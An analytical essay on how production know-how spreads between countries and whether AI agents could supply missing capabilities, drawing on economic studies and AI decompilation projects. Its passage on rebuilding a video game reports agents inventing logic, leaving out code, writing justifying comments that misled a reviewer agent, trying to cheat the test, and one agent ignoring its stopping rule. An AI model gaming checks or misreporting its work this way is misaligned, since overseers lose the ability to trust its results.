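Some people who carry know-how between places stay only a few days. Coscia, Neffke and Hausmann (2020), in *Knowledge Diffusion in the Network of International Business Travel*, used Mastercard's anonymised records of company cards to map business travel between countries from 2011 to 2016. A card issued in Mexico and used in Colombia, for example, counted as a business trip. Coscia writes in a blog post about the study, *The Effect of Shutting Down International Travels*, that doubling the number of travellers from countries that specialise in an industry would raise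 activity in that industry by about 6% to 14% in the country they visit. The researchers compared pairs of countries with different visa rules to check that the travel caused the growth. Travel was more strongly correlated with industry growth than trade, foreign investment or migration was.

The cards showed a traveller's country but not their industry, so the researchers assumed that every industry sends travellers in proportion to its size. If 20% of Japan's firms made cars, they would count 20% of Japanese travellers as car makers. Coscia argues that this can only make the effect look smaller than it is. It also means the data cannot distinguish an engineer visiting to fix a production line from a salesman.

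Firms spent a trillion dollars on business travel in 2017, which suggests that visits offer something that calls don't. Coscia sees the spending as proof that remote meetings don't work, but the study did not compare visits with calls, and firms also travel to negotiate and sell. The travel was heavily clustered. The researchers estimate that Western Europe and North America received the most knowledge and that most poor countries received little.

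Technology already does some of what travel does. Hidalgo's review cites one study in which machine translation raised exports on an international trading platform by about 10%, and another in which the spread of the internet in China increased manufacturers' exports. High-speed rail also helped Chinese regions enter industries less related to their existing ones, although this effect was only a tenth to a fifth as large as the effect of relatedness. Hidalgo judges that such technologies can change the effects of distance but may not be strong enough to remove them.

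### Firms from elsewhere

A company can also carry know-how by opening a plant in a new region. Neffke, Hartog and colleagues (2014), in *Agents of structural change*, used records of every worker in Sweden from 1994 to 2010 to see who brings new kinds of work to a region. They measured how well each new job's industry fitted the region's existing industries and ranked that fit against all the jobs that existed in 1994. A job at the 30th percentile fitted its region better than 30% of the 1994 jobs fitted theirs.

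| Who founded the new plant | Average fit after one year (percentile) | Survived longer where related industries employed more people? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing firm from the region | 59th | No clear link |
| Existing firm from elsewhere | 33rd | No clear link |
| Entrepreneur from the region | 32nd | Yes |
| Entrepreneur from elsewhere | 22nd | Yes |

Outsiders brought the work least familiar to a region. Their industries fit their home regions much better than their new ones, which suggests that they brought capabilities with them. Entrepreneurs started the most unusual businesses, but these struggled to survive in regions without related industries. Only about a fifth of all new plants survived ten years. By then, outside firms had matched or overtaken entrepreneurs as the main source of unfamiliar work. *Agents of Structural Change* (Neffke, Hartog and colleagues, 2018), the published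 article, likewise concludes that new subsidiaries change a region for longer than entrepreneurs' ventures do.

Neffke and colleagues think that a subsidiary can get capabilities the region lacks from its parent, while an entrepreneur has to rely on what is available locally. They add that firms may choose their locations more carefully. If the first explanation is right, a missing local capability need not stop production, as long as someone can supply it from a distance.

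Subsidiaries are therefore perhaps the nearest precedent for an AI agent, though Neffke and colleagues do not make this comparison. A subsidiary in a small Swedish town can consult an engineer at head office much as an entrepreneur could consult an agent. But the parent also sends money, staff and customers, and the Swedish records do not show which of these kept the plant open. Sweden also has good roads, courts and electricity everywhere, so its regions have fewer gaps than poor countries do. Evidence from Hungary also suggests that outside firms bring new kinds of work. Hidalgo's review cites a study by Elekes and colleagues in which foreign-owned manufacturers moved further from a region's existing specialities than local ones did.

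### How often countries leap

Even with all these carriers, countries seldom enter industries far from what they already do. In *Shooting High or Low*, Pinheiro, Alshamsi and colleagues (2018) examined the exports of 93 countries from 1965 to 2014 and found entry into unrelated products in only about 7.2% of their observations. Such entry was more common in countries at a middle level of development and in those with better-educated workforces. In another version of the paper, they estimate that countries entering more unrelated products grew 0.5% a year faster in the short term than otherwise similar countries. Entering unrelated products may not have caused the faster growth, since a country that is already doing well can take more risks.

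The follow-up study, *The Time and Frequency of Unrelated Diversification* (Pinheiro, Hartmann and colleagues, 2021), used a stricter definition of entry. It counted a country as entering a product only if the country had not specialised in it for the previous four years and then kept the specialisation for four more. This excludes many false entries caused by swings in prices or exchange rates. Countries entered unrelated products more often as their economies grew more complex, up to a fairly high level of complexity. Pinheiro and colleagues explain that the simplest economies would gain from entering unrelated products but lack the capabilities to do so, while the most complex have less need to, because the products closest to them are already sophisticated.

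Leaps into less related products can be worth the risk because they can make later products easier to reach. Hidalgo describes a model that he, Alshamsi and Pinheiro built, in which products form a wheel with one hub and many products around the rim. A country that always moves into the most closely related product reaches the hub late. A country that tries for the hub earlier, while success is still unlikely, diversifies faster overall because the hub connects to every other product.

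### What the carriers had and what they did

If people carry know-how, the scarce thing might be their skill, contacts, authority or judgment. The refugee study offers the best evidence on this. The refugees' contacts were mostly in Germany, and Bahar and colleagues left exports to Germany out of their main estimates. Including them raised the estimates by only 2% to 10%. Controlling for German investment in the region did not change the main result, and some of the new exports went to Latin America, where few Yugoslavs lived. So contacts probably explain little of the effect, although the study would count a returnee as skilled even if their main asset was knowing which German firm sold the right machine.

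The effect came mainly from people who had worked in Germany in skilled and analytical jobs, including engineers, technicians and accountants. The researchers roughly calculate that one returnee from an analytical occupation raised exports as much as about 23 from manual occupations. These comparisons are weaker than the main result because they don't correct for refugees' choice of industry. They also can't separate skill from judgment, since much of an engineer's skill is judgment about cases that written instructions don't cover.

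Desh seems to contradict this, because only four of its 130 trainees were managers and the rest presumably learned to make clothes. One possible reason is that Yugoslavia already had plenty of trained factory workers, while manual skill was scarce in Bangladesh, which exported hardly any garments in 1979.

The evidence on authority is weaker. Returnees from occupations with many supervisors appeared to have 25 times the effect of others, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Hidalgo's review describes a study by Prithwiraj Choudhury of research units in India, where managers were assigned regardless of how promising the units were. Units under managers who had returned from abroad patented more. All the managers had authority, so the returnees' advantage came from something they had gained abroad. The study does not show whether they would have achieved as much as advisers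 without that authority.

Know-how has occasionally moved without anyone coming to teach it. Bahar and colleagues cite research by Glitz and Meyersson on East German spies, whose reports from West German industry raised productivity in the matching East German sectors. East Germany had engineers who could use the reports. An informant inside a factory could also have recorded details that nobody would have published, such as where to put a capacitor.

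The cases suggest that people who carry know-how pass it on in at least four ways: by showing, correcting, coordinating and vouching. This list is an inference, and none of the studies measured the four separately. They are worth separating because an AI agent may be able to do some of them and not others.

Showing means letting someone see the work done properly, as when a visitor saw the metal frame on a working laser. It can pass on details that neither person has put into words. An agent that writes software can show all its work because people can read the code. It can only describe a laser, however, and if nobody recorded a detail, its description will omit that detail just as the articles did.

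Slater's apprentices presumably learned as much from his corrections as from watching him. To correct a learner, a teacher has to see the attempt and know what is wrong with it. Collins has since explained the problem with the lead, so an agent that knew his account could look at a photograph of someone's bench and point to the capacitor. Once one person has put a piece of know-how into words, agents could take it to every laboratory with the same problem.

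John Hughes was coordinating when he decided which 100 people and which equipment to put on the ships. A parent company coordinates when it sends the right specialist to a struggling plant. An agent can draw up the list, place the orders and chase the suppliers, but only as far as someone with money and authority allows.

Vouching matters when people have to commit before they can check. A laboratory that fails to match a published measurement has to decide whether the measurement or its own technique is wrong, and it is more likely to keep trying if it trusts the people who published the measurement. Hughes had to persuade people in London to move to an empty plain in the Russian Empire. People trust someone's word in such cases partly because that person has a reputation to lose. An agent has little to lose, but a company that paid when its agent's advice was wrong could provide some of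 the same assurance.

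## The case that AI agents can supply missing capabilities

Optimists expect agents to do much of what travelling experts such as Samuel Slater did, in many countries at once and far more cheaply. They draw on arguments from economists, researchers who study advanced AI, and programmers who have used agents in their work. Most of these people were not writing about poor countries, so applying their arguments to the spread of know-how is an inference. By these arguments, an agent could learn skills from records of experts at work, master many specialities, instruct less skilled workers, and work out from a product how it was made.

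### Learning from records of experts at work

Polanyi could not explain how he kept his balance on a bicycle, but a camera could have filmed him doing it. Machine learning uses such records. Developers adjust the numbers inside a model until its output resembles what experts did, so the model can store a skill that people cannot put into words.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes three ways in which AI makes knowledge easier to copy. AI makes written knowledge more accessible, for instance by reading scanned archives. It learns skills from records of people at work, such as transcripts, eye-tracking data and vehicle fleet logs. It also finds patterns that no person could list, as in predicting the shapes of proteins or spotting fraud. In the paper's example, a shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive what the neighbourhood would buy,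 but Walmart's headquarters, with sales data from every till, may now know better.

The argument holds only if the skill leaves a record, someone collects it, the record covers enough cases, and new cases resemble old ones. Under these conditions, an agent can supply much of what a human carrier teaches by demonstration. If a camera was pointing at the expert's bench, the agent might even pick up details the expert never noticed, such as where a capacitor sits.

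However, records are incomplete. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still fold laundry, button shirts and read faces more reliably than machines do. They also accept that models do worse on rare cases, which leave few examples, and that in medicine mistakes matter most in these cases. They predict that data will accumulate and models will learn to manage with fewer examples, so the human advantage will shrink to ever rarer cases, but they do not estimate how long this will take.

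The objection is weaker in places without experts. A town with no radiologist gains from a model that reads ordinary scans well, even if the best radiologists are better at reading unusual ones. The model can send unusual scans to a specialist elsewhere, if it recognises them.

### Who controls know-how once it can move

Whether a poor country benefits from copied know-how depends partly on who ends up controlling it. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask how this argument changes if that knowledge can be transferred.

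The model uses the property-rights theory of the firm developed by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. Contracts cannot foresee everything, so it matters who owns the equipment and would keep it if the partnership broke down. In a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, for example, the three first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to what each adds to every group they could form.

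The model uses two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the effort's value, from 0 to 1, that a manager could realise alone in their own café.

The division of proceeds gives a weight of 1/6 to a manager's value in partnership with headquarters and 1/2 to their value alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, the partnership counts for λ/6 and the manager can earn nothing alone. If the managers own the cafés, the partnership counts for 1/6 and the fallback for α/2. A further term, for all three working together, is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives managers more reason to make an effort when

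$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If α is 0.2, for example, the condition is met when coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge and assume that a café is worth nothing without it. The O-ring model makes the same harsh assumption, that lacking one capability makes the others useless. If managers cannot pass this knowledge on, owning the second café does not help headquarters bargain with the first manager, because headquarters cannot run the second café without its manager. The benefit of coordination therefore no longer affects the comparison, and the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek concluded.

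If AI turns the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can own, the café and the knowledge can change hands together. The benefit of coordination returns, and central ownership is again more productive whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α. Headquarters gains control, while the managers lose bargaining power and some of their incentive to build skill.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite American retailing, where the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, as evidence that control is already becoming more centralised. Most of this rise happened before modern AI, and large chains have other advantages, such as cheaper supplies, so the figures are consistent with the theory but are not a test of it.

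The model also allows for the opposite effect. If headquarters' own knowledge becomes copyable, local owners can run businesses they could not run before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but expect centralisation to prevail where operations depend heavily on one another.

In a poor country such as Bangladesh, a local owner might use agents to run a plant that once needed a foreign partner. Or a foreign company might use them to run its plant there from abroad, with no resident experts for local people to learn from. Exports would rise in both cases, but only the first would put the country's own firms in control. The optimistic position is therefore stronger as a claim about where production can take place than about who will own it or learn from it.

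### Many specialities in one system

Because one person holds only a personbyte, complicated products need large teams, which have to be coordinated. If each of *n* people deals directly with all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) links, counting each direction separately. Ten specialists have 90 links, and a hundred have 9,900. Routing everything through a central hub cuts the number to *n*, but the hub then has to understand what everyone sends it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that an organisation loses something to delay, misunderstanding and conflicting interests each time knowledge passes from one person to another.

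An AI system holds knowledge from far more fields than any person could study. If a designer's choice of fabric affects the washing instructions, the import duty and the sewing speed, one agent can consider all three together, where a firm might otherwise need three conversations. Some of the coordination between people with specialized know-how would no longer be necessary. The argument assumes that the system is competent in each field and can apply them together to one problem.

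Brynjolfsson and Hitzig formalise the limit on how much a decision-maker can consider. They suppose that a firm has *N* sites, of which headquarters can process only *K̄* at a time. Central ownership is then sure to be better if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{\bar{K}}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 sites, α at 0.2 and a headquarters that can process 25 of them, coordination is worthwhile only if λ exceeds 4.8. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, the threshold falls to 1.2. Coordination therefore becomes worthwhile for λ between 1.2 and 4.8, even though its benefit has not changed.

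Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have seen something like this happen. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), the website decomp.dev announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Projects that used to need close collaboration between people with different skills had become trivial with AI. These skills are all kinds of programming, though, so the case is weaker evidence about products that also need chemists, welders and lawyers.

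AI Snacks' *What AI Can't Learn with César Hidalgo* uses Scrabble to summarise Hidalgo's objection that AI supplies some letters in abundance and others not at all. An agent that supplies only some of the capabilities a project needs can still save a good deal of coordination. If an agent takes over eight of ten specialities, it and the two remaining people form a group of three, with six links instead of 90. The team's output still depends on those two people, but they spend much less time explaining things to colleagues. A small country with two good engineers might then attempt a project that used to need ten.

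### Instructing less skilled workers

Agents may be able to tell people how to sew a shirt or repair a pump, even though they cannot do it themselves. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes this as the first stage of a much larger expansion of industry. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

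Workers in Davidson and Hadshar's scenario would wear sensors, which could be as simple as a phone with a camera and microphone. An AI system would watch the work and give each person specific advice as they did it. It would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and adjust plans when one group fell behind another. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come before robots can do the work themselves, because it needs advances only in thinking and not in robotics.

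The idea has a precedent in the 1980s, when the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system that told its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote co-founder Debbi Fields as saying that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". The system worked from sales forecasts and could not track what workers did with their hands.

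Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Estimated increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | The top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People move into physical work as AI takes over thinking jobs |
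| All three together | About 10 times | The product of the three, rounded down from 12 |

The estimate for workers comes from studies of variation in output, one of which covers mostly manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar define the best workers as those three standard deviations above the average. If output follows a bell curve, as they assume, only about one worker in 740 does that well, so doubling workers' output would require nearly everyone to work at that level. They acknowledge that AI could also make workers more productive than today's best.

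The estimate for firms uses a less extreme comparison, two standard deviations above the average, and the studies behind it imply a gain of 1.7 to 3.7 times. But some of the best firms are good because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains probably counts part of the improvement twice. Davidson and Hadshar use a smaller figure when they estimate how quickly factories could reproduce, assuming that AI control would speed things up two to four times and describing six times as aggressive.

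The tenfold figure does not transfer directly to poor countries. Part of it comes from people leaving office jobs, which would add little in countries with few office jobs. Without that factor, the estimate is sixfold. But workers and firms in poor countries may start further behind the best methods, so they may have more room to improve. Workers there also need less equipment than the word "sensors" suggests. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes low-cost AI that reaches people through voice calls and basic phones.

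This mechanism most directly covers the correcting that human carriers do. An agent with a camera can detect a crooked seam, which a manual cannot. The mechanism also covers one part of coordinating, keeping track of many people's progress. It depends on workers following the advice, employers and regulators allowing constant monitoring, and the camera capturing whatever matters about the task. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that raising productivity this way might reduce freedom.

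Manual skills take practice, so instruction alone will not produce a good tennis player or welder. AI agents could coach workers through every attempt as they practise, and few workers now get that much attention from an experienced colleague. Even with constant feedback, workers would still need repetition, which could delay the gains by months or years in trades that depend on touch. Only experiments with novices can show how long the delay would be.

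Davidson and Hadshar regard the gain as a one-time step, because people can only work so efficiently. In the next stage, factories full of robots would build more robot factories without human labour. They estimate that the number of robots could at first double in roughly a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's stock took six. One of their two methods starts from American manufacturing, whose buildings and machines are worth about twice the value it adds each year. This gives a doubling time of two years, which they shorten because AI would run the factories better.

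They expect doublings to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, perhaps eventually taking only days or weeks, with very small machines in a final stage. Davidson and MacAskill, both Forethought researchers, keep the same order of stages in a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, with AI-directed human labour still first. The robot stage would matter for the spread of know-how because manual skills could then also be copied as files. A place would no longer need people who had practised those skills, though somebody would have to ship the robots there or build them locally.

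### Rebuilding a product from the finished article

A finished product contains some of the know-how of the people who made it, and firms have long taken rivals' products apart to find out how they work. Software offers the clearest case of agents doing the same. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that customers receive. Decompiling means working back to source code. The strictest version, "matching" decompilation, requires the new source code to compile into a byte-for-byte copy of the original file.

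Decompiling a single game used to take volunteer teams years. Simon Willison, a software developer, reports that a project to decompile *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game, went from 20% to 25% of the code matched between early September and mid-November, and then to 45% by 2 December. The project had switched to a newer model and let it work unattended on the easier functions, the small units that make up a program.

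In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes the procedure he gave the agent. The agent picked a function, wrote code for it, checked whether the result matched and tried again if it didn't. After about ten attempts without progress, it was supposed to add the function to a list of difficult ones and move on, though it did not always stop when it should have.

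Models have improved since then. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on a reverse-engineering test. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks at the first try and 68.7% when it had four tries. GPT-6 Astra raised those scores to 88.0% and 99.2%.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes the most instructive project. Heumann and several others set agents to rebuild a commercial first-person shooter. For the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. The agents covered about 80% of the game, which launched, showed its main menu and loaded maps.

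The code was easy to read but wrong. Agents had invented some of the logic and left out parts they judged unnecessary. In one case they replaced a simple memory look-up with a method that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewer missed much of this because the coding agents had added comments justifying the changes, and the reviewer relied on those comments instead of checking the original game. Heumann concluded that nobody had properly defined what counted as correct. The team needed an automatic test that compared each rebuilt function with the original and returned only a pass or a fail.

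Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the test. By October 2026 the rebuilt code included 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The work took three months and, by Heumann's estimate, 600 to 700 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. He estimated that it cost about €1,200 through subscriptions and would have cost more than $200,000 without them.

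Rebuilding takes the place of showing, because the agent recovers details that the original programmers never published. The test corrects errors. Unlike the other mechanisms, it also makes vouching largely unnecessary, because a programmer whose file matches the original byte for byte does not have to trust anyone.

The example's weakness is that software is unusually easy to check. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the sudden progress to this check, to better tools and to groundwork by volunteers. The volunteers had spent five or six years on many of the games that AI recently finished. The same approach works wherever someone can compare old and new output, as with the programs that banks run overnight. Elsewhere, agents are more likely to produce work that looks finished but is not, like what Heumann's team had after a month.

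Physical goods are even harder to reverse-engineer. A steel bar, for example, carries no record of the furnace temperatures used to make it. Agents could still propose one change after another for people to test, since a copied laser either works or does not, and a laboratory can measure a bar's strength. But every attempt would use up materials and time, and a failed test would seldom show which of many steps was at fault. Reverse engineering is therefore likely to spread know-how in software much sooner than in steel.

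Owners of the original software also have reason to resist. Koebler reports in 404 Media that people have used AI to write mostly functional clones of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design programs. The clones' status under copyright law is unclear. Small game developers told the outlet that people regularly copy their work with AI. Cheap copies of expensive software would benefit a poor country, but they would also make it harder for its own developers to earn a living from original work.

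### What cheap copying does to the arithmetic

When people learn a trade from one another, it spreads roughly as fast as they can teach it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in a country know a trade and each trains two apprentices over four years, who then train others at the same rate. The number of people who know the trade triples every four years and reaches 8,100 after sixteen. If the country had started with ten people, it would need a little over eight more years to reach that number. This is partly why a small group of newcomers, such as the Desh trainees in Bangladesh, can matter so much.

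A developer pays to train an agent's model once, and each further copy costs only the computing power to run it. The thousandth town can have the agent as soon as the second, apart from the time it takes to connect and adapt it. Unlike John Hughes's 100 ironworkers, who had to leave Wales to work on the steppe, an agent can work in a new place without leaving the old one. If a better way to diagnose a fault is discovered at one plant in Mexico and the developer adds it to the model, every other plant can use it after the next update.

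Unlike people, a stored model does not lose skills when they go unused. A country that relies on one could still lose access to it, for example if the company that runs it raises its prices or withdraws it, and by then the country might have few people who can do the work without it.

Agents can have a large effect even if they supply only some of what an industry needs. In the earlier example, a factory needed fifty things, each with a 95% chance of being in place, and had about an 8% chance of having them all. If agents made forty of them certain, that chance would rise to about 60% (0.95^10). The 60% figure assumes the other ten were already likely. If one of the ten were a power supply with a 20% chance of being adequate, the factory's chance of having everything would be about 13%.

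## The case that AI agents meet the same bottlenecks

César Hidalgo expects the capabilities that agents lack to decide most outcomes. In a 2026 episode of the podcast AI Snacks, as the hosts summarise it, he called AI's knowledge jagged and compared it to a Scrabble game that hands out many Rs, As and Ts but no Us or Es. A player with those letters can write RAT, TAR and ART but not TRUE. Work that needs only the capabilities AI has speeds up dramatically, but work that needs a missing one has to wait for somebody who has it.

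American industry may have met this problem with earlier technology. *Bottlenecks, Sectoral Imbalances, and the US Productivity Slowdown*, by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, examines why productivity has grown so slowly since the 1970s even though computers and electronics have improved so fast. It proposes that an industry benefits fully from better inputs only if its suppliers improve together. The Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a product with inputs A, B and C, whose maker cannot use great improvements in A and C if B lags. The paper found support for this in data on patents, productivity and purchases between industries. The data come from a rich country that already had suppliers of nearly everything, so the drag could be larger where whole industries are absent.

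Hidalgo counts judgment among the letters that AI does not supply. He argues that AI is very smart but does not choose directions, so the best organisations will be built around people who can see where a system is heading. He also says that judgment is hard to observe, which makes his claim hard to test. Agents do make choices within a task. The ones rebuilding old games, for example, picked which function to attempt next. The claim is more convincing for decisions like which industry a region should enter. A government makes few of those and waits years for the result, so both it and a model have few examples to learn from.

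He also thinks people are completely wrong to believe they can copy knowledge by writing it in a book or training an AI on it, according to *The 3 Laws of Knowledge*, the show notes for a December 2025 interview. In his view, knowledge is more like a living thing, which needs the right people, the right surroundings and constant exercise to survive.

Hidalgo is more careful in his own book, *The Infinite Alphabet*. "Knowledge can be copied, but that doesn't mean that it is easy to copy," he writes, comparing the task to moving a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle from one table to another with bare hands. For example, inventors patented cotton-spinning machinery in the 1730s, but two mills that tried to use the patents in the 1740s failed, and mechanical spinning took another two decades to take shape.

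Models already do skilled work that nobody wrote down for them, so the version in the show notes is too strong if it means that a model cannot have a skill. The jigsaw is a better objection because it concerns how many pieces have to arrive together. Some of those pieces are not in any one person's head. Hidalgo draws on Linda Argote, who studies how organisations learn, for the idea that a firm stores knowledge in the links between its people, tools and tasks, such as who can use which machine and who is good at which job. Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, could have built a website like Netflix's, but Netflix also knew how to fill individual orders from a single distribution centre, whereas Blockbuster's staff worked in thousands of shops.

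Even with an agent that could explain exactly how Netflix worked, Blockbuster would still have had to do that reorganisation. But a new firm, as Netflix once was, has no old links to undo. So Argote's point gives more reason to doubt that agents can turn round an old state steelworks than that they can help somebody start a small mill.

### Specifying, checking and maintaining

Hidalgo also thinks that people need skill to use AI well, which is the idea of absorptive capacity applied to AI. Someone with real architecture experience, he says, gets far more out of a coding agent than someone without it. He compares AI to a telescope for exploring codified knowledge and advises people to use it in their own field, where they can catch plausible-sounding errors.

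Suppose the owner of a small dye works in a town with no chemist asks an agent why her cloth fades. The agent needs to know how hard the water is, how hot the bath gets and what the supplier actually put in the drum. A good agent would ask, but the owner may have no way to measure these things. She also cannot check the new recipe herself, because any fading would appear only after a customer had washed the cloth ten times. A year later the supplier changes the dye. The agent could write another recipe in minutes, but only if somebody notices that the old one has stopped working.

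A competent checker can make an agent's plans much more reliable. For example, if an agent plans a 20-step process and gets each step right 98% of the time, the whole plan is right about 67% of the time. If someone on site catches four out of five of its mistakes, that rises to about 92%. A town without such a person pays the same price for the agent but gets a much less reliable process.

Firms can build this kind of knowledge on purpose. Hidalgo told Thought Economics that everyone who joins Schindler, the Swiss lift maker, spends their first six months on service calls, even a future finance chief. Countries have a similar task. The World Bank argues that importing AI tools is not enough, and that governments must adapt them to local languages, institutions and data while building skills.

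A firm depends as much on the know-how around it as on what its manager knows. *Methods and Concepts in Economic Complexity* (2018) therefore distinguishes individual from collective know-how. In an illustrative example that is not from the paper, a product needs 50 capabilities, and a firm lacks one only if its manager and its city both lack it. The manager has a 50% chance of having each capability. If the city has a 90% chance of having each, the firm has all 50 about 8% of the time. If the city's chance is also 50%, the firm has them all less than once in a million tries.

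Now suppose agents raise the manager's chance to 90% in both cities. The firm in the stronger city then has everything about 60% of the time, and the firm in the weaker city about 8% of the time. The weaker city gains far more in proportion but only reaches the level where the stronger city started.

The need for skilled users may also be a limitation of today's tools. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Björkegren (2026) distinguishes AI that makes information abundant from AI that makes intelligence abundant, and asks whether the second kind would let poorer countries leapfrog human knowledge work or leave them behind. A shopkeeper who couldn't guide an agent through each step of a marketing plan might still give it the whole job and see whether sales rise. This works when the user can judge the result, but it doesn't help the owner of the dye works, who finds out that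 a recipe is bad when a customer complains.

### More parts, more ways to fail

Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021), in *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, a Stanford working paper, explain how growth can be slow while inventions multiply. (Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the later paper on how AI makes local knowledge easier to copy.) Their model starts with a firm that wants to put an idea with *N* elements into practice. Doing so involves *M* fail points, steps that the firm might get wrong. The firm does not know in advance how well it will manage each step, so the model gives each one a random quality *X*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The worst step sets the quality of the whole:

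$$B = \min(X_1, \dots, X_M) \qquad A = P(N) \times B$$

*P*(*N*) is the quality the product would have if every step went perfectly, and *A* is the quality the firm achieves. Adding elements raises *P*, which is the benefit of complexity, but it also raises *M*, which is the drawback.

The average value of the worst of *M* such steps is 1/(*M* + 1), which is 0.5 for one step, 0.2 for four and 0.09 for ten. So for the average firm to do equally well with a ten-step product and a one-step product, a perfect ten-step product has to be worth about five and a half times as much as a perfect one-step product.

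This is harsher than the O-ring formula. In the earlier example with ten capabilities, raising three of the four weak ones increased output 27-fold. If the worst step alone sets the quality, those three improvements add nothing, and output triples only when the fourth weak capability is raised too.

To get from firms to growth, the model has each firm pay a fixed cost *F* to enter, discover its *A*, and rent capital *K* at interest rate *r*. Its profit is *A*√*K* − *rK* − *F*. Firms keep entering and bidding up the interest rate until the expected profit is zero, which gives

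$$r = \frac{P(N)^2}{2F\,(M+1)(M+2)}$$

The paper's own formula looks different because it subtracts capital where it should subtract the rent on capital, but *r* moves in the same direction in both. Households save a fixed share of income, so the economy grows faster when *r* is higher. When *P* and *M* are large, adding an element speeds up growth only if it raises *P* by a larger percentage than it raises *M*.

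In Benzell and Brynjolfsson's example, a watchmaker has to get every part right and align it with every other part, so a watch with *N* parts has *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 points where it can fail. A watch with ten parts has 55 and a watch with eleven has 66, so the eleventh part is worth adding only if it makes a perfect watch roughly 20% better.

The watchmaker can reduce the count by building the watch in modules, where a part has to fit only the others in its module. For a device with 100 parts, the paper's formulas give these totals:

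| How the maker organises 100 parts | Fail points |
|---|---|
| Every part must fit every other part | 5,050 |
| 20 modules of five parts, and the modules must fit each other | 490 |
| 20 modules of five parts that work independently | 300 |
| Every part works independently | 100 |

A part that the maker can buy as a commodity does not count as a fail point. Benzell and Brynjolfsson do not discuss agents here, but an agent that reliably does the bookkeeping or the customs forms in effect turns those steps into commodities. If agents removed six of ten fail points, average quality would rise from 0.09 to 0.2. But they would add nothing where the weakest step is one they cannot do.

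Agents could also increase complexity by making it easier to design products with more parts. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, where each extra input makes a product more valuable but less likely to get made. Firms in that model choose more inputs when inputs are easier to find. By analogy, if agents made production more reliable, firms would choose products that are harder to make, which would offset part of the gain in reliability.

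A better design sometimes avoids the trade-off. The patent for Frank Whittle's jet engine of 1940 labelled about 50 parts, compared with 196 for a modern propeller engine with less than a third of its power. But jets complicated the work of aircraft makers. Hidalgo recounts that they had to redesign the entire airframe, and not all of them succeeded.

Evidence for the model is thin. It predicts that as products grow more complex, a few firms will pull far ahead of the typical one. Benzell and Brynjolfsson tested this with American payroll data and found that the gap widened in three of four sectors, most of all in retail. The exception was manufacturing, which makes complex products such as watches and jet engines. The gap could also have widened for other reasons, including the advantage that large chains get from better data.

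### When everyone gets the same letter

Agents are available almost everywhere at about the same price, which suggests a further argument for the sceptics. A capability that every country receives at once gives none of them an advantage, so scarcity and high prices move to whatever agents do not supply. This argument is an inference from several sources, none of which makes it in full.

Making shirts requires good designers and a good port. Suppose one country rates 0.9 for design and 0.3 for its port, and another has the reverse. If output is the product of the two ratings, each country produces 27% of the maximum. Agents then raise design to 0.9 everywhere. The country with the good port rises to 81%, while the country with the good designers stays at 27%. Its competitor now produces three times as much, which probably lowers the price of shirts, so it may end up poorer than before.

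Economists have made parts of this argument. Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021), in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, assume that growth needs a scarce input that digital technology cannot duplicate. If ordinary labour and capital depend on that input strongly enough, making either of them more abundant lowers its own price. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) applies similar reasoning to workers in Latin America. It argues that as AI makes codified knowledge abundant, the expertise people gain only by doing a job becomes scarcer and more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, expects countries to lose the option of growing by exporting services such as call centres and back-office legal work, as India and the Philippines did. Those two countries had a capability that others lacked, and AI agents are now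 making it widely available.

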